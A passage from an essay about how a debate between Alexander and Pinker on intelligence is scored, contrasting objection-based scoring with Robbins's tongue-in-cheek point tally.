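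The line for objections leaves the most room for disagreement because each man's score depends on a single objection. Someone who tested Alexander on the need for experiments, or Pinker on his past predictions, might give a different score. They would have to justify it by citing the passage that answers the objection or confirming that the reply contains no such passage.

Robbins uses a different method to reach her total of two and a half points for Pinker and one for Alexander. She gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism, then deducts half a point because he took fifty pages to say so. He gets another point for the phrase "moods with decimal points", and one more because her Rand shares his confidence that people will stay in charge. Alexander gets his point for defending calculation. Her scoring is a joke, but many serious readers also score debates by counting the sentences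 they already agreed with.
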